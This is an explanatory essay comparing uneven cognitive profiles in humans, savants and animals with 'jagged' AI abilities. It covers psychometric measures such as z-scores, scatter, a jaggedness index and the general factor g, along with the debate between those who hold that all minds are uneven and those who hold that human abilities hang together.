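# Uneven abilities in humans and animals as a comparison for uneven AI

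## What an uneven cognitive profile is and how it is measured

A cognitive profile is the pattern of one individual's scores across several abilities, such as vocabulary, mental arithmetic and visual reasoning. Psychologists make these profiles for people, often to look for a learning difficulty or the effects of a brain injury, and in the last few years researchers have begun to make them for AI systems. The AI profiles are very uneven by human standards. In 2025, systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, as Metz (2026) reported in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, leading chatbots told an engineer to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, even though he had to take his car there.

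Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The word goes back to a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem no harder but that it cannot do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, popularized the word in July 2024 with the phrase "jagged intelligence". According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, he conceded within half an hour that he might have picked it up from the earlier paper.

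People disagree about how unusual the uneven abilities, or "jaggedness", of AI systems are. Some say humans are uneven too, and point to savants, dyslexic readers and chess masters. Others, including Karpathy, hold that a person's abilities mostly rise together, unlike an AI system's. Settling this disagreement requires ability profiles of both humans and AI systems, measured in comparable units.

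In *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues (2014) describe the uneven cognitive profile of FC, an autistic man they tested in his early twenties. His IQ was 68, lower than about 98% of people's, and he did very poorly on vocabulary and general knowledge. But he scored at the 95th percentile (on norms from 1985) on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns. He also named 60 out of 60 musical notes without a reference tone and gave the right weekday for 18 out of 20 past and future dates.

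Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, tested an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on ten browser tasks modelled on an intelligence test for children, and told it to act as a 16-year-old. On the usual scale, where 100 is average, its results work out to 137 for verbal ability, 167 for working memory (holding and rearranging digits and letters), 52 for visual reasoning and 68 for speed. Its overall score was 103, almost exactly average for a teenager, but each of the four separate scores was more than 30 points away from that.

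### Standard scores, scatter and base rates

Raw scores do not make a profile, because thirty words defined and eight digits repeated are in different units. Testers therefore turn each raw score x into a standard score, or z-score. They subtract the average μ of a reference group and divide by the group's standard deviation σ, which measures how widely its members spread:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

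If adults average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a person with 65 points has a z-score of +1.5. When scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people have z-scores below −1 and about 2% have z-scores below −2.

The Wechsler scales, the most widely used intelligence tests, print the same information in other numbers. Each subtest gives a scaled score with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Groups of subtests combine into index scores, and all of them into the IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A scaled score of 7 and an index of 85 thus both mean z = −1. In z-scores, FC and GPT-5.4 look like this:

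| | FC | GPT-5.4, acting as a 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | −2.67 | +2.47 |
| Working memory | −1.67 | +4.47 |
| Visual reasoning | −0.47 | −3.20 |
| Processing speed | −3.07 | −2.13 |
| Full scale | −2.13 | +0.20 |

The scores in the GPT-5.4 column are less reliable than their decimal places suggest, although the pattern of high and low scores is better supported than the size of the highest ones. Shen and colleagues wrote their own tasks but scored the results using the norm tables of a test with different items. Also, only about four people in a million would have a z-score of +4.47 or higher, and a sample of a few thousand children is too small to calibrate a scale that far from the mean.

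Scatter is the spread of one person's scores across tests, often given as the highest minus the lowest. FC's scores on thirteen subtests ranged from 1 on Information, a set of general-knowledge questions, to 11 on Matrix Reasoning, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern. The difference is 10 scaled points, or 3.3 standard deviations. To interpret this figure, one needs to know how much scatter healthy people show. Scatter grows with the number of tests because each one adds another chance of an unusually high or low score. All tests also have some error, so some scatter would appear even in a person whose abilities were all equal.

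Clinicians therefore need a base rate, which is how often a given result occurs in the healthy general population. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* provides one for six tests of planning, self-control and similar skills. The gap between a participant's best and worst test was at least one standard deviation in 96% of participants and at least two in 52%, so a clinician who treated a gap of two standard deviations as a symptom would wrongly diagnose about half of healthy adults.

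Unlike scatter, which describes an individual, the positive manifold describes a tendency across a population for people who do well on one mental test to do well on the others. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score 2 standard deviations above the mean on one will average 1 standard deviation above the mean on the other. The stronger the correlations between tests, the flatter the typical profile.

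Statisticians summarize the positive manifold in a general factor, g, and a test's loading is its correlation with g. McCrea and Robinson (2011), in *Visual Puzzles, Figure Weights, and Cancellation*, cite loadings for the adult Wechsler test that range from 0.78 for Figure Weights, a task about balancing scales, to 0.37 for Cancellation, in which people cross out target shapes against the clock. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores on that test that is associated with g, here about 61% and 14%. The general factor describes correlations, whatever causes them, and is quite consistent with the existence of someone like FC.

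### The jaggedness index

For AI systems Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a single number. They take the system's score on each task i, convert it to a z-score against a human sample, and clip the result at a limit C, for instance 3:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

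The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all N tasks, with z̄′ as their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

Suppose a system has z-scores of +6, +1 and −1 on three tasks. Clipping turns the 6 into a 3. The mean is then 1, the scores lie 2, 0 and 2 away from it, and J is the square root of 8/3, about 1.6. Without clipping, J would be about 2.9.

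The limit is needed because the human standard deviation is a poor unit when nearly everyone gets the same result. Suppose 99 in 100 adults see that a car has to be driven to the repair shop. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a single wrong answer puts a chatbot about ten standard deviations below the human mean. If every adult passes, or none does, σ is zero and the division is undefined. Clipping keeps one such task from outweighing the rest. But it also gives the same score, +3, to a system slightly above the limit and to one a thousand times above it, so a system that exceeded the limit on every task would get a J of zero however uneven it was.

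A J of zero doesn't show how capable a system is, because a system equally bad at everything gets the same J as one equally good at everything. J also depends on the choice of reference group. Morris and colleagues illustrated the measure with a J of 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on only two tasks. They compared the model with experts on mathematics and with people in general on visual puzzles. If they had used ordinary adults for mathematics too, the model's score there would probably have hit the limit, and J would have been near 2.0.

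Neuropsychologists have long computed much the same quantity for people, which they call dispersion. The participants in *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* had an average dispersion of 8.69 on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, which is roughly a J of 0.87. FC's thirteen subtests give a J of 1.18.

J also counts each task on the list once, but people seldom use a system that way. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works out how this affects benchmark averages, using a model in which a system's error in a region of tasks grows with the region's size. If one region holds a tenth of all tasks and another holds nine tenths, a benchmark that weights them equally reports the plain average of their errors. But nine tenths of users' tasks fall in the larger region, where the error is higher, so the average error users experience is about 1.6 times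 the reported one.

### Uneven compared with whom

People use "uneven" for three different comparisons, and arguments about AI slide easily between them.

A Wechsler test compares a person with other people of about the same age. FC's scaled score of 2 for vocabulary means that he explains words much worse than most men of 22. Compared with any other species, he has an enormous vocabulary, and he can even describe in words how he works out weekdays. Similarly, a bird that finds hundreds of hidden seeds months later is remarkable among animals but may be ordinary among birds of its own kind. J compares an AI system with a sample of humans. So differences between people do not by themselves show that the human species has an uneven mind, and a species can be specialized without its members having uneven profiles relative to one another.

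A further peculiarity of comparing AI with humans is that a test standardized on humans cannot show what all humans are bad at. The test's makers give it to a large sample, find the average raw score and relabel it 10, 100 or zero, depending on the scale. If the average adult can repeat seven digits, a raw score of seven becomes zero, just as seventy would if the average were seventy. The average person therefore scores zero on every test scaled this way, so their flat profile follows from the scoring and is not a finding about the mind.

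Scoring a person against AI models instead of other people would reveal hidden limits and make an ordinary profile look uneven. The digit tests in the adult Wechsler scale stop at eight or nine items. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built counterparts for AI with sequences of up to 1,600 items, and scored models against the distribution of other models. To use invented figures, if models averaged 400 digits with a standard deviation of 100, a person who managed seven would score 3.9 standard deviations below average. The same person might well score above average on another of their tests, spotting what is missing from a picture, where models have improved slowly.

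Morris and colleagues accept this. They call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and their definition counts a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as the human baseline. Percentiles have the same problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind proposal, would profile a system on ten mental faculties by the share of a sample of adults that it outperforms, and the median adult would score 50% on all ten.

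One alternative is to identify what each task demands, then estimate a system's abilities from the items it passes and fails. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) does this for eight dimensions. The strongest included semantic memory (general knowledge), language and social cognition, and the weakest included planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that a hidden thing still exists). This ranking still depends on how hard the items chosen for each dimension are.

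Human norms are still useful. People deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a task start from what they would expect of a person, and a profile in human units shows where those expectations will be wrong. The norms also make it possible to compare how much one person's scores vary across a set of tests with how much one system's scores vary on the same tests. But they cannot support the claim that the human mind is inherently even.

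### Uneven or merely erratic

Suppose two systems take a test with 50 arithmetic questions and 50 map questions, and each gets 50 right. The first gets all the arithmetic questions right and all the map questions wrong every time it takes the test. The second gets 25 right in each subject, but which 25 changes when the questions are reworded. Only the first has an uneven profile, and a user can plan around it. The second could have a J of zero and still be harder to rely on.

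Most popular examples of jaggedness are erratic failures. In 2024, Karpathy gave the example of a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Like the advice to walk to the repair shop, this is a failure on one item and does not show that a whole ability is missing. GPT-5.4's weakness in visual reasoning is better evidence of a broad gap because it extends across three subtests. The model earned 15 to 26% of the available points on those, compared with 78 to 91% on the three verbal subtests.

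Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, found both kinds of unevenness in one experiment. They gave 30 language model variants 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each produced. Models did better in some domains than in others. The number of ideas also varied from question to question, most of all in the best models. Part of that variation may come from the scoring, because a count that cannot fall below zero has more room to vary when its average is high. Burnell and colleagues warn that even repeated runs of one task can produce "wildly different results", particularly when the task has many steps.

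A profile is therefore worth interpreting only if it keeps its shape when measured again. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a profile stability index to check this. The tester scores a system in ten domains, changes the test conditions, scores it again and correlates the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the system's strongest domains are still its strongest. A value near 0.5 means that the profile is halfway between unchanged and randomly reshuffled. Because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, a system whose scores all fell by the same amount would still count as perfectly stable.

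## The view that uneven ability is the rule and AI is one more case

Many people respond to claims that AI is jagged by pointing out that human abilities are jagged too. Andrej Karpathy, for example, shared a cartoon in *2025 LLM Year in Review* with human intelligence in blue and AI in red, and wrote that he liked it for showing that human intelligence "is also jagged in its own different way". This is compatible with his view that a person's abilities mostly rise together. For example, everyone may be better at talking than at long division, even if the best talkers are usually also the best at division.

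Other drawings show human ability with smooth edges. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a sketch by the writer Tomas Pueyo that shows human capability as a blue circle. Measuring everything in human units produces that shape.

### The case against a single scale

The most developed argument for this view comes from Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds from less to more intelligent. Their summary on Schwitzgebel's blog gives the usual ranking, in which frogs are smarter than nematodes, cats than frogs, apes than cats and humans than apes. People who apply the model to AI put "narrow" systems such as chess programs below humans, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level,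 and superintelligence above it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Even a very simple creature achieves some goals in some environments, and no finite creature could achieve all goals in all environments. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and it has as many dimensions as there are kinds of goals and environments.

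Turning all this into one number would require listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each counts, scoring a mind on each and combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no list and no set of weights is neutral. If one method gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that was about as plausible would give a very different number.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose mind A scores 9 out of 10 on language and 2 on navigation, while mind B scores 4 and 8. If language has weight w and navigation has weight 1 − w, their overall scores are

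$$S_A = 9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w, \qquad S_B = 4w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 4w$$

A ranks higher if w is above 6/11 (about 0.55), and B ranks higher if w is below that. No fact about the two minds determines which weight is right.

But if A were better at both tasks, it would come out ahead whatever the weights. So the argument rules out a complete ranking of minds but allows a partial one. The weights also matter less when abilities correlate strongly, because most ways of combining the scores then put people in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this, writing that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". A single scale might therefore work tolerably for comparing humans with one another but badly for comparing a human with a bat or a chatbot.

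*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a well-known joke from a parody called "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which claims that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume or weight. A cargo ship is larger than a person by all three measures, so the joke is a good reply to the argument that machines cannot surpass humans because intelligence has many dimensions. It does not help with mixed cases. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but usually lighter, so which is larger depends on the purpose of the comparison.

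To complete their argument, Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that humans are narrow too. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They learn to talk easily but find it hard to reason about abstract propositions, and their working memory is small. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people could achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. These two examples are weaker than working memory because they show limits of the body, while working memory limits thinking itself. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences to support the claim that human skills are also fairly separate from one another.

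### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University. Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that a mind can be general without being humanlike. Dogs and octopuses are general intelligences in her sense because they combine information from different senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. She thinks chatbots now do this too. She reserves the term "strict AGI" for systems that behave just like a normal human across cognitive tasks.

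Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they have extreme abilities and serious deficits by human standards. "Savant" is a word for disabled people with an extraordinary skill, and many autistic people object to it. Her examples date from the time of GPT-4, which did much better than the average person on many standardized exams. Chatbots could also write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed.

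She concludes that AI may never pass through a humanlike stage. To reach strict AGI, developers would have to fix the deficits and deliberately weaken the abilities that exceed ours, which they have no reason to do. A savant system could become a superintelligence without resembling a person, so anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign might miss the change.

Schneider grants that humans have characteristic defects too, such as confirmation bias and a working memory that holds only about three to seven items, but she treats these as different from AI's defects. Human errors often come from fatigue, emotion or limited memory, whereas someone can corrupt a language model by tampering with its training data. Most people also do not routinely make up facts the way chatbots do.

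Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the terms "familiar intelligence" and "strange intelligence". A mind is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), another intelligence may differ from ours both in what it knows and in the distinctions it uses to organize that knowledge.

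How strange a mind seems depends on who is judging it. A typical student finds a person who can name the weekday of any date stranger than a roommate, and most people find octopuses stranger than dogs. But octopuses, like us, have bodies, look for food and mate. AI systems have no evolutionary history or biological needs, run on inorganic hardware, and get their goals from their makers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call AI "the strangest intelligence we have yet to encounter", even though they treat it as one more uneven mind.

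In *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel (2023) explains why a strange mind would have both remarkable successes and silly failures. He argues that the world is too complicated for any limited mind to work out in full, so every mind uses simplified models and shortcuts, and different shortcuts succeed and fail in different places. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game go four games to one in 2016. It won with the help of moves that experts found bizarre, and in the game it lost it made mistakes typical of simple computer programs. This explanation for unevenness applies to humans, animals and AI, but it does not show how uneven each should be.

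### What one failure or one high score shows

If intelligence were a single quantity, one absurd mistake could show that a system had little of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the example of image classifiers, programs that label the objects in pictures. Researchers can make a classifier get a picture badly wrong by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such errors to mean that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels and had built only a "Potemkin village". In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued from experiments that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see.

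Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with Ilyas. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. On their view, an odd failure reveals a blind spot but is little evidence about the rest of the system.

They are equally cautious about high scores. People who do well on an IQ test may also have a broader set of abilities, but that correlation within one species may not hold for a language model. An average overall score would suggest that a teenager has roughly average ability on many kinds of task, but GPT-5.4 got an average overall score without being near average on any of the four component scores.

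This is sound advice about single results, but a long run of failures on related tasks is much better evidence, and even a single failure can matter a great deal to a user. *On Jaggedness* (2026) distinguishes work where one success is enough, such as finding a proof that others can check, from work where one mistake can cause irreversible harm. The essay also warns against judging a very uneven system's progress by its worst ability, because by the time that ability reaches the human level, most of the others will be far above it.

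### Human intelligence as a specialization

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reach a similar conclusion from the limits on what any mind can learn. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that people call human intelligence general only because they define generality by what humans can do. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive. Walking across a room feels easier to us than chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

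Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. They write that he is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and only seems good because other humans are worse. This shows only that human chess ability has a low limit, not that humans are specialized. If machines beat us by the same margin at everything, our abilities would be uniformly low. Moravec's paradox supports their case better because it contrasts something we do well with something we do badly.

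Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. According to the Long Now Foundation, the physicist David Deutsch similarly believes that the human brain has evolved a universal reasoning capability that nobody yet understands. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in principle and Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what a person can learn in a lifetime.

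Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that any limited system has to specialize. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among N tasks, each task gets E/N, which approaches zero as N grows. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do them better. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but learning to read helps with both law and chemistry. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but point out that it can do harm when the tasks compete. So how specialized a mind needs to be depends on how much its tasks have in common, which is an empirical question.

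Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem applies here too, because a system may learn some tasks quickly and others slowly, and measuring its overall speed requires deciding which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

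### Does it follow that AI is no more uneven than we are?

Every mind is uneven, but some may be more uneven than others. Similarly, every country has some income inequality, but South Africa has much more than Denmark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

Their argument also makes it difficult to compare amounts of unevenness. If no list of tasks is neutral, no measure of unevenness is neutral, and critics who say that AI is more uneven than people have to specify which tasks they mean. But they can do this. For example, someone choosing an assistant for office work can list the job's tasks and ask whether a person's abilities or an AI system's vary more across them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have no objection to such judgements, since they hold that general intelligence is "always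 relative to the range of goals and environments of interest".

The human limits that Chilson and Schwitzgebel list are unlike the failures that led people to call AI jagged. A person who cannot sense electrical fields lacks a whole ability and can plan around it. A chatbot that solves olympiad problems and then tells someone to walk to the repair shop without his car has failed at something people find far easier than olympiad problems. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts AI with people, whose skill at one thing can often predict their skill at similar things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine insight with surprising errors inside a single domain, but they offer few human examples of this. The closest is optical illusions, which people know about and can check with a ruler.

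A good reply to part of this objection is that people have arranged their surroundings to cover their own weaknesses. Schwitzgebel notes that headlights, lane markers and smooth roads suit human eyes. A self-driving car has to use roads designed for human vision, so its mistakes may look more foolish than they would on roads designed for it. An AI's mistakes may also look more foolish when written instructions leave out what a human reader would take for granted.

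Different minds may also be uneven for different reasons. Limited resources may push every mind towards shortcuts, but different things can determine which shortcuts each mind uses. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes animal intelligence, including ours, as a single point or "a little cloud" in a large space, and says that it arose from a fundamentally different kind of optimization than AI did. If so, knowing how a dyslexic reader's abilities differ from other people's may be little help in predicting where a chatbot will fail. The essay *On Jaggedness* accepts that humans are jagged relative to each other, but still raises the concern that AI might be jagged in a way that human institutions cannot handle. A system that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging people's intentions would be dangerous, even if it is normal for minds to be uneven.

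### What the view predicts about people and animals

If uneven ability is the rule, healthy adults should have large gaps between their own abilities. The results from the tests of planning and self-control fit this prediction, although measurement error accounts for some of the gaps. A harder test is how strongly abilities correlate, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the correlations among human skills to be weak. Strong correlations would not justify a single scale for all minds, but they would mean that such a scale describes people better than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suppose.

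If uneven ability is the rule, one ability should be able to fail or excel without the others. Dyslexia and savant skills would then be extreme cases of ordinary variation. If dyslexia nearly always came from a general weakness, and savant skills from a general strength, the view would lose its best human examples.

If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, people should learn quickly when a task resembles those that humans evolved to do, and should never become very good at other tasks. Years of practice at chess or mental arithmetic should mostly improve that one skill. Evidence that training in one skill makes people better at many unrelated ones would count against this view.

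Among animals, the species best at a task should be the ones whose way of life depends on it, and they should often be unremarkable at other tasks. A discussion in The New Atlantis of an argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly even says that whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent is "not really a meaningful question". If species that did well on one task tended to do well on all the others, the question would have a fairly clear answer.

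## The view that human abilities hang together and AI abilities do not

The opposing view is that a person's abilities mostly rise together and an AI system's do not. Karpathy made this claim in March 2026 in an interview on the No Priors podcast, *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*. He said that working with coding agents feels like talking to "an extremely brilliant PhD student" and a 10-year-old at the same time. He added that humans are "a lot more coupled" and that "you wouldn't encounter that combination" in a person.

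Melanie Mitchell, the Santa Fe Institute scientist who wrote the essay in The Yale Review, makes a narrower claim about how well one skill predicts similar ones. She cites Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of 190. Every model that Apple tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

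The kiwi problem is weak evidence for Karpathy's claim, because a system that solves one version of a sum and not another may be inconsistent at arithmetic without being much better at some abilities than others. Irrelevant numbers also confuse some schoolchildren, so a fair comparison would give people the altered problems too. Karpathy's claim is about abilities as different as programming and everyday judgement, and psychologists have studied how such abilities correlate in people for more than a century.

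### How strongly human abilities correlate

Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's results in four subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell similar notes apart. "English" here covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography. Every pair correlated positively:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
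| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Musical talent correlated more strongly with performance in Classics than with the ability to hear differences in pitch. Spearman inferred that all six measures depended on one common ability, and that musical talent depended little on a special musical ear.

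He also thought that the true correlations were higher than these, because errors of measurement weaken a correlation. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation between two measures, p and q, by a term that reflects how well repeated measurements of each agree with one another:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{pq}}{\sqrt{r_{pp}\,r_{qq}}}$$

Spearman checked the formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, while the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Correcting for this inconsistency raised the correlation between their hits to 1.00, as expected. For the schoolchildren, the formula put the correlation between general intelligence and sensory discrimination at 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in another. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the corrected figures are rough,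 and the uncorrected ones are safer evidence.

Spearman noticed that correlations among students at Columbia University were smaller. He attributed this to students choosing their own subjects and concentrating on them, and recommended studying pupils who all take the same lessons. If he was right, shared schooling is part of why human abilities look linked.

John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human cognitive abilities* (1993). He arranged abilities in three layers, with many narrow ones at the bottom, a few broad ones in the middle and general ability at the top. As Johnson (2005) points out, Carroll did not test this arrangement against rival ones. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* applied newer methods to some of the same data and concluded that he had probably found too many broad abilities. It also found that almost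 all of the broad abilities added little or no useful information beyond general ability, which if anything strengthens the case that human abilities hang together.

Bryan and Mayer's *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (2020) combined 60 articles and found that broad abilities, such as spatial and quantitative reasoning, correlate at 0.52 to 0.66 on average, depending on the statistical model. An average near 0.95 would have suggested that these were all the same ability, and one near 0.05 that they were independent. These averages are well above the weak correlations that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected. Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations, but Johnson (2004) calls their existence a "well-established fact".

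Most of the early studies tested people in Western countries, so Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for data from non-Western, nonindustrialized countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* reports a general factor in 94 of 97 data sets. On average, the factor accounted for about 46% of the variation in scores, much as in Western samples. Warne told Utah Valley University, where he worked, that they chose places where the factor would be least likely to appear if it were peculiar to Western culture.

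The general factor found in each country could differ, depending mostly on vocabulary in one and on memory in another. Wilson (2023) reviewed 57 studies that checked whether tests group together in the same way across cultures. Many also checked whether the tests had the same loadings. The results strongly supported a common structure.

### What these correlations mean for one person

Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.6 and scores follow a bell curve. People with a z-score of +2 on one ability then average +1.2 on the other, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8. About 7% of them score below the population average on the other ability, and only about 1 in 30,000 has a z-score below −2. If the abilities were unrelated, those figures would be 50% and 1 in 44. So a person who is brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another is possible, but Karpathy is right that you would rarely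 meet one. However, the bell curve is least reliable at such extremes, and a person has many pairs of abilities that could show such a gap.

Correlations also determine how high people's jaggedness indexes tend to be. If the average correlation among a large number of tests is r̄, about r̄ of the variation in scores comes from differences in people's overall levels, and the rest is within people:

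$$\text{average of } J^2 \approx 1-\bar{r}$$

An average correlation of 0.6 therefore gives a typical J of about 0.63. Scores on single tests contain more error than scores for broad abilities and correlate less with each other. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* reports an average dispersion of 0.87 among healthy adults, which would fit an average correlation of only about 0.25.

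Even if human abilities were unrelated, a typical J would be only about 1. GPT-5.4's four scores on Shen and colleagues' tests, clipped at 3, give a J of about 2.7. The tests' norms are shaky, but if every score were half as far from the mean, J would still be about 1.6. If those scores are even roughly right, GPT-5.4 was more uneven than a typical person would be if human abilities were unrelated.

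### Multiple intelligences and the psychometric reply

Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, introduced in 1983, is the best-known rival to the idea of a single general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on it. *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) defines an intelligence as a potential to process information in order to solve problems or make things that a culture values. It lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (control of movement), naturalistic (telling kinds of object apart), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself).

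Gardner and Moran describe the intelligences in their theory as "relatively independent". Politicians and business people often have a "searchlight" profile, with several intelligences of similar strength. Artists and scientists more often have a "laserlike" profile, with one or two that are much stronger than the rest. Gardner and Moran think their theory explains savants and people with brain injuries better than a single IQ does.

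In *Beyond g*, Visser tested the claim that Gardner's intelligences are independent by giving 200 people two measures of each intelligence and a separate test of general ability. All the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability, and there was a large general factor. One of the tests with the highest loadings on that factor was a measure of naturalistic intelligence. But the musical and bodily measures, and one of the two intrapersonal ones, did not correlate significantly with general ability. The musical result conflicts with Spearman's, perhaps because he used a ranking of pupils taking lessons, which may partly have reflected how well they learned from a teacher.

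Gardner and Moran object to paper-and-pencil tests and want to measure bodily skill through movement and social skill through dealing with people. They report that such methods revealed distinctive profiles in children as young as three or four. But we would expect distinctive profiles even if abilities correlated at 0.6, so the profiles do not show that the abilities are independent. Gardner and Moran also suggest that correlations between tests could reflect interactions between the intelligences. This makes the theory hard to test, because high correlations would not count against it even though low ones would support it. Warne accuses Gardner of dismissing evidence against his theory in *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, a chapter from one of Warne's books on RIOT IQ.

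Still, Gardner seems to be right that some abilities are more loosely tied to the rest than others. Bryan and Mayer (2021) examined 87 studies and found that abilities concerned with people, such as emotional and social intelligence, are distinct from abilities concerned with things. This weakens some of Karpathy's examples. He complains that coding agents are worse at anything "softer", such as telling jokes or guessing what a user had in mind, but humour and social understanding may be loosely tied to technical skill in people too. Karpathy agreed when his interviewer, Sarah Guo, said that someone can be very good at maths and still tell a really bad joke.

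### The claim about origins

Karpathy also claims that AI abilities are uneven because AI systems acquire them differently from animals. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), he argues that animals evolved among many different tasks and hostile rivals, "where failing at any task means death", so natural selection pushed them towards general ability. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving particular kinds of problem and select the versions that users like best. A model does not die if it cannot count the r's in "strawberry", so nothing forces its makers to fix that failure.

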